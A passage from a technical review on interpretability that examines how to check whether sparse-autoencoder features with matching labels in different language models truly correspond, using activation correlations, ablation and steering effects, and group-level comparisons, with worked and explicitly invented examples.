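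Wrong labels can also lead a researcher to the wrong partner. Balcells and colleagues traced a feature for panic through six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 from each layer to the next. Its label changes from "terms related to panic and anxiety" to "instances of the word 'panic'" and then, in layer 4, to "words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". In layer 5, the correct partner is labelled "words related to the concept of panic". But layer 5 also contains the feature from the table labelled "words related to seriousness and urgency", and a judge with only the labels might well choose it.

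Better labellers would fix some of these mistakes, but an accurate label can still hide a difference. Peng and colleagues give the description "telescopes and astronomical optics" to a pair of features, one from each embedding model, with a correlation of 0.604. These are some of the texts they list, with each feature's activation:

| Text | Gemini feature | Nemotron feature |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the two key properties of a telescope | 0.222 | 0.127 |
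| A description of a large radio telescope project | 0.094 | 0.033 |
| Advice against zoom binoculars for astronomy | 0.023 | 0.203 |
| A description of the lenses in a compound microscope | 0.000 | 0.149 |
| The name "Lens Creek" | 0.000 | 0.052 |

Judging by these texts, the Gemini feature responds to telescopes, including those without lenses, while the Nemotron feature responds more to lenses and optical instruments. The description fits the texts that activate both. The pair would count as a match at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.6 but not at 0.7.

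Another of their pairs, described as "trigonometric half-angle identities", has a correlation of 0.578. The Gemini feature also fires on several texts about double-angle identities, on which the Nemotron feature fires weakly or not at all. The Gemini feature seems to be broader, so the share of each feature's firings that overlap with the other's would be more informative than the correlation alone.

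### Corpora, thresholds and effects

An activation test in English can miss differences that appear only in Serbian, as well as some within English. In the example with plural subjects and nouns for people, the two features would fire on exactly the same tokens if every plural subject in the corpus named people and nouns for people appeared only as plural subjects. Peng and colleagues note that their correlations depend on the texts they use. When they compared SAEs trained on different collections, they tested each pair on both collections separately, because the share of matches can change with the texts even when the dictionaries stay the same.

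A large corpus doesn't solve this if the relevant texts are rare. Suppose two features fire on the same 10,000 English tokens, and one of them also fires on 100 tokens of Serbian in Cyrillic script. Their Jaccard index is 0.99, although they disagree on all 100 Serbian tokens. Reporting scores separately for each language or type of text would reveal the problem.

The threshold for counting a match is also a convention. Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold exists for calling a neuron universal, and they apply their cutoff of 0.5 to the excess correlation over a baseline rather than the raw correlation. Peng and colleagues took their default of 0.7 from earlier work. Balcells and colleagues used 0.95, and more than half of the features had no match at that threshold, even between neighbouring layers of one model.

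They set the threshold at 0.95 by showing an experimenter pairs of features with their GPT-3.5 labels, asking whether the meanings seemed equivalent, and adjusting the threshold after each answer. This was sensible for their purposes, but a researcher could not use the threshold as an independent check on labels, because it was based on judgements about labels.

Features with similar activations may still have different effects on a model's computation. Balcells and colleagues set features in one layer to zero and measured how much this changed features in the next. On average, pairs with more similar activations showed larger effects, but the relationship was weak, especially when similarity was measured with the Jaccard index. Some of the small effects may be misleading, since another feature in the earlier layer could have kept the later one active. Features in separate models can't affect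 each other, so a researcher has to ablate each one in its own model and compare how the outputs change.

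## Checking matches by comparing causal effects

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared features across models by their effects as well as their activations in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the study whose one-layer language model had three features for base64 strings. The researchers trained a second one-layer model from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on it, and looked for pairs of features with similar activations. For example, a feature for Arabic script in the first model had a partner in the second that also fired on Arabic script. The researchers also compared the features' output weights, which measure how much each feature raises or lowers the score of every possible next token.

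In a one-layer model, a feature's output weights describe almost all of its effect, because little more than a normalisation step separates the feature from the output. In a deeper model, later layers also respond to the feature, so a researcher has to change its activation and run the rest of the model to find out what it does.

### Direct effect, ablation and steering

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Let $W_U$ be the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into logits. A feature with activation $a$ and decoder vector $d$ adds $a\,d$ to the vector at its own layer, and its *direct effect* on the logits is roughly $a\,W_U d$. The researcher can calculate this effect from the weights, but it leaves out everything later layers do in response to the feature.

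To include the later layers, she changes the vector $h$ at the feature's layer and runs the model from there:

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - a\,d, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,s\,d$$

Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution, so it changes nothing where the feature isn't active. In the formula for steering, $s$ is a typical strong activation and $\alpha$ is the dose. Steering works on any text, but it shows how the model responds to the feature's direction, which may differ from how the model normally uses the feature.

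Labels written from activating texts often fail to predict a feature's causal effects. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons in two ways. They checked whether each neuron fired on the texts that fit its label and on no others. They also replaced the neuron's activation on one text with its activation on another and checked whether the output changed as the label implied. Even the highest-confidence labels did badly on both tests.

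In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) labelled features from their outputs instead of the texts that activate them. They used either the tokens that a feature directly affects most or the tokens that became more likely when they amplified it. In steering tests, these labels captured a feature's effects better than labels from activating texts did, and combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall. A researcher could give every feature an input label and an output label, and accept a pair of features only if both labels match. But output labels can also be coarse. For example, "plural verbs" would fit both a feature that makes "are" more likely and one that makes "bark" more likely.

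### A procedure for two models

Suppose feature $f$ in model A and feature $g$ in model B have the same label. A researcher can compare their effects by combining steps that several 2026 studies used separately.

The researcher needs texts that the labeller did not see, and both features have to fire at the same place in each. If the models use different tokenizers, she also has to align the tokens. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) handled four tokenizers by extending each model's window of tokens until all four windows contained the same text, then reading the activations at the last token. One token per model was enough for 93% of windows. The researcher should also record how often only one of the two features fires, because the ablation test excludes those texts. A pair that agrees on a few shared texts may still fire separately most of the time.

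Ablation doesn't require choosing a strength, but an SAE rebuilds vectors imperfectly, and this error can distort the result. A researcher who compared the untouched model with one running on a rebuilt vector minus the feature would measure the error along with the feature's effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoided this by using the rebuilt vector in both runs. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, instead subtracted the feature's contribution from the original vector.

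The typical length of a token's vector differs by a factor of about a thousand across the four models that Ognev and colleagues studied, so steering by adding the same number in both models would not be a fair comparison. They set $s$ for each feature in each model to the median of that feature's 20 strongest activations, and used the same values of $\alpha$ everywhere.

To compare the outputs, the researcher needs a list $V$ of words that both models can produce. For each word $w$ and text $c$, let

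$$\delta_A(w,c) = \log p_A(w \mid c) - \log p_A^{-f}(w \mid c)$$

where $p_A^{-f}$ is the probability after ablating $f$. A positive value means that the feature makes the word more likely. If a tokenizer splits a word, the researcher adds up the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Most words are implausible in any particular text, so it makes sense to keep only those to which at least one model gives some minimum probability.

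The score for the pair is the correlation between the two sets of changes, averaged over the set of texts $C$:

$$R(f,g) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \operatorname{corr}_{w \in V}\big[\delta_A(w,c),\ \delta_B(w,c)\big]$$

A score of 1 means that the effects have the same pattern in every text, although one model's effects may be larger.

Many disturbances could make a model less certain and push it toward common words such as "the", so even unrelated features may have correlated effects. The researcher therefore also calculates this score for mismatched pairs, pairing $f$ with other features in B, and sets a threshold that few of these pairs exceed. As in an activation test, features that concern the same subject but have a different label make a harder comparison than random ones. The fraction of label matches above the threshold is the confirmed share for causal effects. Running the test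 on two copies of one model trained from different starting points would also help show how high the score can realistically go.

### Two features that raise different words

In a constructed example, models A and B each have a feature labelled "plural nouns". Both fire on every plural noun, including "dogs" in "The dogs", so they would pass an activation test. Model B also has a feature labelled "words before a verb", which fires on "dogs" too. The table gives $\delta$ for six possible next words.

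| Next word | A, "plural nouns" | B, "plural nouns" | B, "words before a verb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | +0.9 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| have | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| is | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| has | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| and | 0.0 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| of | 0.0 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| **Correlation with A's feature** | | 0.00 | 0.99 |

A's feature makes a plural verb more likely and a singular verb less likely. The feature with the same label in B makes the noun phrase more likely to continue, as in "The dogs and the cats", and makes all four verbs less likely by the same amount. Its effects are uncorrelated with those of A's feature. B's other feature is the better causal match, although it has a different label and its effects are only about 60% as large.

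The choice of words affects the result. If the researcher had tested only the four verbs, B's "plural nouns" feature would have had the same effect on each, so she could not have calculated a correlation. One text is also too few, because either feature might have a different effect after "The girl feeds the dogs".

### One dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues compared labels and causal effects across four models with one to two billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They trained one SAE for all four, with a dictionary of 32,768 entries and a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Training ties each entry to the same texts in every model, whereas entries with the same number in two ordinary dictionaries can mean unrelated things.

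Training encourages each entry in the shared SAE to activate similarly across the four models in two ways. In about half of the training steps, the SAE picks the 128 active entries from all four models' activations combined, and in the rest it picks them from one randomly chosen model's activations. Each model's activations on the dictionary also have to help rebuild the other models' vectors. When Ognev and colleagues later let each model's encoder select entries alone, an entry's activations in two models had a median correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.43 for the best matches between separately trained SAEs. Because of how the SAE was trained, this is weak evidence that the models would have had matching features without it. But the correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia text, which they had not used to train the SAE.

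They then tested whether matched features get the same label. They picked 280 candidates from the dictionary, 250 that depend on context and 30 that detect particular tokens, and labelled 90 of the 280 blind. For each feature, they wrote a separate label from each model's strongest activations before comparing the four labels. All four labels described the same concept for 88 features and partly agreed for the other two.

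This result doesn't give a success rate for the whole dictionary, because the researchers chose the 250 candidates partly for their high correlations across models. It also shows only that features which fire together usually get the same label, while a researcher who matches by label needs to know the converse, whether features with the same label fire together. Two of the paper's example entries share the label "word-initial uppercase fragment", so collisions occur in this dictionary as well.

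An automated test on 100 entries, sampled by how often they fire, gave less favourable results. A language model wrote one label for each entry, and Ognev and colleagues used FADE to score that label in all four models. Only 10.6% of the label-model pairs reached a clarity of 0.9. With ordinary SAEs for the same models, 4.1 to 10.2% did.

To compare effects, the researchers steered with each of the 280 candidates at four times its typical strong activation and listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most on average. The lists for the same entry in two models had a median overlap of 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched entries. Direct effects alone gave an overlap of 0.27. Both figures are probably too low, because the comparison treats translations as different tokens. For example, an entry about geological strata promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents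 in Qwen. However, some entries for word fragments produced incoherent lists in every model. The mismatched control is also a weak test, since two unrelated features would rarely share any of their top 30 tokens. Comparing different entries on related subjects would have been a stricter test.

Ognev and colleagues also gave labelled entries an input score, for how well an entry captures patterns in the text, and an output score, for how clearly it affects what the model writes. Across pairs of models, the input scores had a mean correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48. These correlations don't compare the words that entries promote, so an entry could have a high output score in two models and promote different words in each. In FADE, faithfulness, which depends on steering, had a similar correlation across models to the output scores, at 0.37 to 0.46, while the three measures based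 on activations correlated at about 0.9.

Finally, they steered the models with 12 labelled entries while the models continued 16 fixed prompts. Language-model judges, which were not told which texts had been steered, marked whether the labelled concept was present and rated coherence from 1 to 5.

| Dose $\alpha$ | Rise in how often the concept appeared | Coherence with steering | Coherence without steering |
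|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 to 0.22 | 3.0 to 3.3 | 3.1 to 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.30 to 0.42 | 2.2 to 2.7 | 3.8 to 4.3 |
| 4 | About 0.5 | Fluency collapsed | 3.8 to 4.3 |

The coherence figures exclude Gemma, whose texts scored below 2 even without steering. The unsteered scores differ between doses because the researchers sampled text differently at the lower doses. Steering with random entries at matched strength changed how often the concept appeared by at most 0.04, so the rise was due to the particular directions, not just the size of the disturbance.

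At a dose of 2, steering with entries for geological strata and for text in capitals worked in all four models, and steering with entries for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Steering with entries that detect month names, large quantities or the years in citations did not work at any dose. A month-name entry can fire on the same words in every model and have an accurate label, but these tests provide no evidence that the models use it the same way.

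Ognev and colleagues conclude that the features are only partly aligned in function, and they decline to claim that a shared entry is causally equivalent across models. This is reasonable, since the overlap is well above the control but far below 1. They used four small models and only English text, and took activations from about 85% of the way through each model.

### Matched entries that never fire

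A researcher can also match features by the direction of their decoder vectors, as SAE Match does for the layers of one model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests whether a close match of this kind guarantees a causal effect. The main experiment used a toy model rather than a language model. The toy model compresses 32 known features into eight numbers and then reconstructs the features. After training, it represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on the eight numbers, matched each of the 22 features to the dictionary entry with the most similar direction, and counted a match as successful if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

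In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched entries never fired in 500 samples that contained the feature. One of them had a cosine similarity of 0.92, so it would have counted as a success. The abstract says this happens to up to 77% of the features that pass the threshold, but 77% is 17 of 22, the share of all matched pairs, including those below the threshold. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control of numerical errors, 18 pairs passed and three of their entries never fired. In a good SAE, all 22 pairs passed, but two entries never fired even though their cosine similarities were above 0.999.

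Those two nearly perfect matches failed because the toy model had stored pairs of features in opposite directions along one axis. The SAE learned one entry for each axis, and an entry can only have positive activations, so it fired for one feature and never for the other. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine and therefore matched the entry to both features. Ablating the entry had no effect on the second feature, because there was no activation to remove. Steering the entry with a negative value, however, raised the second feature's output by 310 and 203 times the average change in the other outputs in the two cases, so a steering test would accept the pairs that an ablation test would reject.

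The same could happen to "singular" and "plural" if a language model stores them in opposite directions. A researcher who matched directions between models but ignored their sign could pair a feature that fires on plural nouns with one that fires on singular nouns. She would catch this before running any intervention if she kept the sign and checked that both features fire on the shared texts.

Bal also tried the test on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 83 hand-written concepts. Bal had to estimate each concept's direction from eight texts with the concept and eight without, so he lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and the matched entry for one of them never fired. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how often this happens. The audit also compares known or estimated directions with an SAE's entries, not the features of two models, so it shows what can go wrong in cross-model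 matching but not how often.

### Effects that change with the text

One feature can have different effects in different texts, even within one model. Its decoder vector always points the same way, but later layers combine it with the rest of the text. Hoang and colleagues measured this in Gemma 2 2B, using three SAEs for layer 12. They ablated each feature in up to 64 texts, recorded the change in every logit, and compared the directions of these changes. If $v_i$ is the change in text $i$, scaled to length 1, the average agreement over $n$ texts is

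$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

This value is 1 if the ablation always changes the logits in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the changes are unrelated.

Some of the features help the model recall which country a city is in. Only 5 of 7,715 such features in one SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in the third had effects that mostly followed a single direction, even though the facts don't change. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually involving several directions.

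Features that were active across copying, rule-following and translation tasks were even less consistent, with three of 239 having effects in a single direction. Hoang and colleagues point out that a feature involved in copying has to make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. The features still affected the model's performance. In a task where the model had to find a label given earlier in the prompt, ablating nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating similar sets of random features left it at 93.6% on average.

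These results cover one layer of one model, and the categories depend on thresholds that the researchers describe as reporting conventions. They are a reason to compare models on the same texts and to correlate the effects within each text. Suppose A's copying feature raises "apple" and B's raises "car" in one prompt, and the words are reversed in another. Averaged over both prompts, the two features have identical effects, although they disagree in each one. Testing A and B on different prompts could instead make matching features look different, because two features that both copy correctly would raise different words.

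The researcher can measure how much this matters by shuffling the texts and comparing $f$'s effects in one text with $g$'s in another. If the score stays the same, both features push a fixed set of words. If it drops sharply, their effects match because they vary with the text in the same way.

### Redundancy, steering strength and later layers

Ablation can miss a real effect if other features carry the same information. Suppose model A has one feature that makes plural verbs more likely, and model B has two, either of which is enough. Ablating A's feature changes the verb, but ablating either of B's features alone changes nothing. A researcher who compared A's feature with each of B's separately would find no causal match, even though the models handle plural verbs in much the same way. Ablating both of B's features together would reveal the effect. Collision clusters suit these joint tests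 because their members have the same label. A positive result would be evidence that the two clusters match, but it wouldn't show which individual features correspond.

Features that fire on a single word and its variants are easy to identify in any model, and Cho and colleagues found signs of redundancy in them. Ablating such a feature usually made its word less likely, and the drop was significantly larger than for control features in 178 of the 208 layers they tested across five models. But the word's rank among the model's predictions, as read from the same layer, usually stayed within twice its previous value. This was true for 96 to 98% of features with SAEs from the LlamaScope collection and 62 to 71% with the GemmaScope SAEs for the two Gemma 2 models.

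The models themselves may explain some of this gap, which the abstract presents as a difference between SAEs on the same base model. The causal results for LlamaScope come only from Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, and those for GemmaScope come only from Gemma models. Gemma 3 1B offers a fairer comparison, because Cho and colleagues tested it with two kinds of SAE. With GemmaScope, ablation had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers, and 91% of words kept their rank. With SAEs trained with a different method, BatchTopK, the effect was significant in 18 of 25 layers, and 68% of words kept their rank.

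If the choice of SAE can make this much difference within one model, a failed causal match between two models may have more to do with their SAEs than with what the models learned. Using the same training method for both SAEs would reduce this risk. Repeating the test with a second kind of SAE would show how much of the result depends on the method.

Steering avoids some of the problems with redundancy but requires choosing a strength. Ognev and colleagues used the same multiple of each feature's strong activation, which is a sensible convention but may still disturb one model much more than the other. An alternative is to adjust the strength until both models' next-word probabilities have changed by the same total amount. Neither choice is clearly right, so it is safer to test several strengths and report the results for all of them. The most useful strengths have a clear effect compared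 with random directions and leave the text coherent. At a strength of 4 in the SharedSAE experiment, much of the change in output may have been damage.

A feature's measured effect also depends on its layer. In Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues found that ablating features in the last quarter of the layers lowered the target word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablating features in the first quarter, while early ablations disrupted later layers more. A correlation ignores differences in the size of effects, but small effects are noisier. The researcher should therefore pair features from similar depths, or at least compare the matched pairs with mismatched pairs from the same two layers.

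Even at matched depths, later layers in the two models may use the same information differently. Comparing direct effects with ablation results can help identify these cases: if $W_U d$ favours the same words in both models but ablation changes different ones, the disagreement arises in the later layers. In the SharedSAE experiment, direct effects overlapped more than effects measured by steering (0.27 compared with 0.19). This fits the explanation, although only about 15% of each model's layers came after the features. The effects of features from earlier layers may diverge further because more layers follow them.

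Such a difference is evidence that the two features do different jobs, even though the difference lies in the layers that read them. Both models may still represent plural nouns.

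## From a count of shared labels to a claim about shared features

A researcher with a list of label matches can run the activation and causal tests in sequence and count the matches that remain. The final count depends partly on the order of the steps, because each step removes features that are then never tested in the later ones.

### An audit with invented numbers

In an invented example, models A and B each have a dictionary of 1,000 labelled features. A researcher looks for identical labels and finds that 700 of A's features have the same label as at least one feature in B.

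Some of these features could be matched to the same partner, and allowing each feature only one partner leaves 420 pairs. Within each label, she pairs the features whose activations correlate best. She chooses the pairs on half of her corpus and tests them on the other half, so that chance correlations used to choose a pair don't also count as evidence for it. Of the 420 pairs, 180 have a correlation of at least 0.5 on the second half.

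Ablation takes extra runs of both models for every pair and text, so she tests a random 60 of the 180 pairs. She sets a threshold that only 5% of mismatched pairs exceed. If none of the 60 pairs had similar effects, about three would pass by chance, but 36 pass. The estimated number of causal matches is therefore $180 \times 36/60 = 108$. For the uncertainty, she can use Wilson's interval for a proportion $\hat p$ from a sample of $n$:

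$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.6$, $n = 60$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval runs from 0.474 to 0.714, or about 85 to 129 pairs. This interval accounts only for sampling error, and a different corpus, threshold or SAE could move the estimate further.

| Step | Features in A | Share of A's features | Wording that the step supports |
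|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 700 | 70% | "These features have labels that also occur in B." |
| One partner each | 420 | 42% | "These features can each have their own partner with the same label." |
| Activation test | 180 | 18% | "These features and their partners fire on much the same words in this corpus." |
| Causal test on 60 pairs | About 108 | About 11% | "An estimated 85 to 129 of these pairs also have similar effects on the next word when ablated." |

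If she reported that 70% of A's features do the same job in B, she would overcount by about 592. The 108 causal matches are 26% of the 420 pairs but only 15% of the 700 features, so the confirmed share also depends on which total she divides by.

McCann recommends similar care with claims about a single model. A statement that a model uses a "plural nouns" feature for some task should mean only that it uses one of the features with that label. After the first step of the audit, the researcher can't make even that claim about either model, because she hasn't yet tested what any feature does.

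The 11% also needs a ceiling to compare it with, because two SAEs trained on the same model don't learn identical features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature there. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. To estimate her own ceiling, the researcher could run her whole audit on two SAEs trained on model A. If it confirmed only 400 of 1,000 features, 108 would be about a quarter of what her procedure can find.

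Labels helped predict which features reappear. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, and GPT-5 distinguished the two kinds from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. It would therefore make sense to sample labels about strings and labels about meaning separately, and to report a confirmed share for each.

Counting every feature equally can also make two dictionaries look less alike than they are in use. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with different starting points in three small language models, weighting each feature by its mean squared activation. The weakest features, with about 10% of the total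 weight, accounted for 28 to 40% of the mismatch between dictionaries, while the strongest, with about half the weight, accounted for 16 to 29%. The researcher could report what share of activation her 180 matched features carry, as well as how many there are.

### Matches that the labels miss

The audit starts from identical labels, so it can't find features that fire alike but have different labels. To estimate how many it missed, the researcher draws 100 of the 300 features in A whose labels don't appear in B. For each, she searches B's dictionary for the most highly correlated feature that isn't already in a confirmed pair and applies the same two tests. If 18 pass both, she would estimate another 54 causal matches among the 300, with a 95% interval of about 35 to 80.

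Another 520 features may also have real counterparts with other labels. Of these, 280 were left unmatched when she allowed each feature only one partner, and 240 had a partner that failed the activation test. If 10 of a random sample of 100 pass both tests, that adds about 52 matches and brings the total to 214, or 21% of A's features, with an interval of roughly 17 to 26%. Matching by label first would have found only half of these matches.

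This search gives each feature up to 1,000 chances to pass by luck, so the threshold should come from a baseline like the random mixtures that Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons.

Pairing by activation from the start is a simpler way to avoid missing these matches. The researcher correlates all one million possible pairs, keeps the best one-to-one pairs above her threshold, compares the effects of a random sample, and reads the labels last, so the labels only describe matches she has already found. Lan and colleagues also paired by correlation first, although their later keyword filter could remove real matches. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, their filters left only 7% of the pairs.

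Starting with activations would cause problems if many features had similar effects without firing together. Suvorikova and colleagues give a reason to expect few such pairs, at least under one definition of causal similarity. They measure how well two features' effects agree over all texts, including those where only one feature fires. If the later layers responded linearly, with a fixed matrix $J$ from the feature's layer to the output, this similarity would be

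$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho \cdot \cos(J d_f,\ J d_g), \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_f a_g]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a_f^2]\;\mathbb{E}[a_g^2]}}$$

where $a$ is a feature's activation and $d$ its decoder vector. For features that rarely fire, $\rho$ is close to the Pearson correlation. A cosine can't exceed 1, so two features with a $\rho$ of 0.3 can't have a causal similarity above 0.3. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs for the same model, but the algebra also works for two models if each has its own $J$ and both outputs cover the same list of words.

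Real models aren't linear, so the limit is only a guide. The limit also doesn't apply to a score that uses only texts where both features fire, such as the correlation of ablation effects in the procedure for two models. A researcher who uses that score still needs the activation test.

### When the right unit is a group

Activation-first matching still pairs features, and a match can fail simply because one dictionary splits a concept that the other keeps whole. Ronge and colleagues give an example in which one "San Francisco" feature in an SAE with a million entries becomes eleven in an SAE with 34 million.

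Suvorikova and colleagues calculate how such a split affects activation similarity. Suppose that several features in B divide up the texts on which one feature in A fires, and that each fires exactly as strongly as A's feature does on its share of the texts. The similarity between A's feature and one of B's is then the square root of the fraction of A's squared activation that falls on that share. The similarity is 0.5 with four equal parts and 0.30 with eleven. None of these pairs would pass a threshold of 0.7, even though B's features together fire exactly as A's does.

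Dictionaries can also divide the same concept differently. In a constructed example, A has three features that divide plural nouns by grammatical role (subject, object or after a preposition), and B has three that divide them by kind (person, animal or thing). A corpus contains 90 plural nouns, ten for each combination of role and kind. Each feature fires on 30 nouns and shares ten of them with each feature in the other dictionary, so all nine pairs have a Jaccard index of $10/50 = 0.2$, even though A's three features together fire on the same 90 nouns as B's.

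A more general reason for such disagreements is that some concepts may need several dimensions. According to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), if an SAE is allowed fewer active entries than a concept has dimensions, it can't reconstruct the concept accurately without splitting it into many entries. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every SAE, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE could describe the plane with different directions.

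They found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable features of different SAEs covered much the same part of the layer's vector space. This overlap is evidence that something reproducible underlies the features. But the shared part had an effective dimension about 60% of the whole layer's, far more than one would expect for a concept such as plurality, so the overlap doesn't show that the "plural nouns" features of one SAE correspond as a group to those of another.

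A coarse label is the right level of detail for some claims. If the claim is that both models represent plurality, the researcher doesn't need to know which feature in model A corresponds to which in model B. A finer label could hide the agreement, because "plural subjects" and "plural nouns for people" wouldn't match. But she does have to show that the group of features with the coarse label in each model responds to plurality as a whole, and specifically to plurality rather than to a broader category.

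### Testing a group's combined activation and effect

The researcher should choose the groups before comparing the models, for instance by taking every feature in one layer of each model whose label concerns plural nouns. If she added or dropped features after seeing the results, she could make almost any two groups agree. For each word $t$, she adds up the activations of the features in group $G$, dividing each by its typical strong activation $s_j$ so that no single feature dominates:

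$$T_G(t) = \sum_{j \in G} \frac{a_j(t)}{s_j}$$

She can then correlate these totals across the two models, or compute a Jaccard index between the sets of words on which at least one member of the group fires in each model. To compare effects, she ablates the whole group at once in each model by subtracting $\sum_{j \in G} a_j d_j$ from the layer's vector, then correlates the changes in the two models' next-word predictions. Ablating the features together also catches effects that she could miss by ablating them one at a time, when other members of the group produce the same effect.

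Two large groups of features can agree simply because they are large. A group with hundreds of features may fire on most words, and removing that many features could damage any model in similar ways. The researcher therefore needs control groups of the same size with similar firing rates. Lan and colleagues used this kind of control when comparing how features are arranged, and every concept group scored higher than random sets of the same size. A stricter control is a group on a related subject, such as singular nouns. If model A's plural group agrees with model B's singular group as closely as with B's plural group, she has evidence of shared features for nouns but not for plurality.

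She should also repeat the test without some of the features. If two of the 60 account for the whole effect in A, the other 58 contribute nothing to the causal match, whatever their labels.

A method from Suvorikova and colleagues falls between matching features in pairs and matching them in groups. It gives each feature a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. It then moves all the weight from one dictionary to the other while keeping the total distance moved as small as possible, where two features are farther apart the less they fire together. This calculation, known as optimal transport, includes a small penalty that spreads the weight out. In the example with 90 plural nouns, about a third of the weight on each of A's three features would move to each of B's, and nearly all the weight on A's group would move to B's group.

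The fractions can differ by direction. In two SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of features that both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of one feature's weight went to the other, but that weight made up only 54.76% of what the other received. A one-to-one match would have hidden this difference. The fractions also depended on the texts, differing between stories about families and stories about animals in 91 of 120 tests. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that the fractions alone don't establish that features have the same meaning or the same effects.

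### Grouping by description and by attribution

Two projects from 2026 automate the grouping, but only within a single model. Both start from an attribution graph, which shows the internal units that contributed to a particular output and how they affected one another. Researchers usually sort these units into groups by hand, which can take one to two hours per graph.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* used GPT-5 mini to sort features by their descriptions. The model named groups for the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches, and then merged or dropped groups as needed. The paper tested this method on Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Gemma can answer by first recalling Texas. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two others it missed relevant features, and in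 one there were none to find. Setting the activations of these groups to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, so the descriptions had identified features that affected the answer.

As another check, a language model judge read a group's description and tried to pick, from ten feature descriptions, the one that belonged to the group. It was right 80.8% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 66.6% of the time for the human groups. That comparison favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini had formed them from descriptions. When the judge had to identify texts that activated the group, automatic and human groups scored almost the same (81.7% and 81.8%). On arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier work had found.

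The groups also depend on the prompt. In the Dallas example, the instructions allow features for several southern states to merge while Texas stays separate, but another prompt might call for a different division. A researcher comparing two models would have to use the same prompts and grouping instructions for both.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead groups neurons by what they do on a set of prompts. A neuron's input profile estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation, and its output profile estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely answer. The input similarity $u$ and output similarity $v$ of two neurons are the cosines between their profiles, with negative values set to zero. Their combined similarity is the harmonic mean $2uv/(u+v)$, averaged over the prompts. If $u$ is 0.9 and $v$ is 0.1, the harmonic mean is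 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same word but have opposite effects score zero.

With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group pushed all the listed answers in opposite directions, compared with 10 to 23% of pairs under standard clustering methods. Opposing effects within a group can cancel out when the group is ablated. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Ablating the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, while ablating a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. A labeller who saw only activating texts might have given neurons from both groups the same label about southern places.

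The profiles from Arora and colleagues would suit matching groups between models, although the researchers didn't use them that way. Both profiles refer to words in the prompt and possible answers, so they don't depend on a model's internal coordinates. A researcher could compute them for two models on the same prompts, add up the token scores within each word that the tokenizers split differently, and compare the groups. Because the profiles come from gradients, which estimate the effect of small changes, she would still need to ablate the matched groups to confirm the result. The match would apply only to the kind of prompts she used.

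### Which match suits which use

The right test depends on what a researcher wants to do with the match.

| Use | What has to correspond | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Describing what both models represent | Groups of features | Combined activation, with related subjects and an untrained model as controls |
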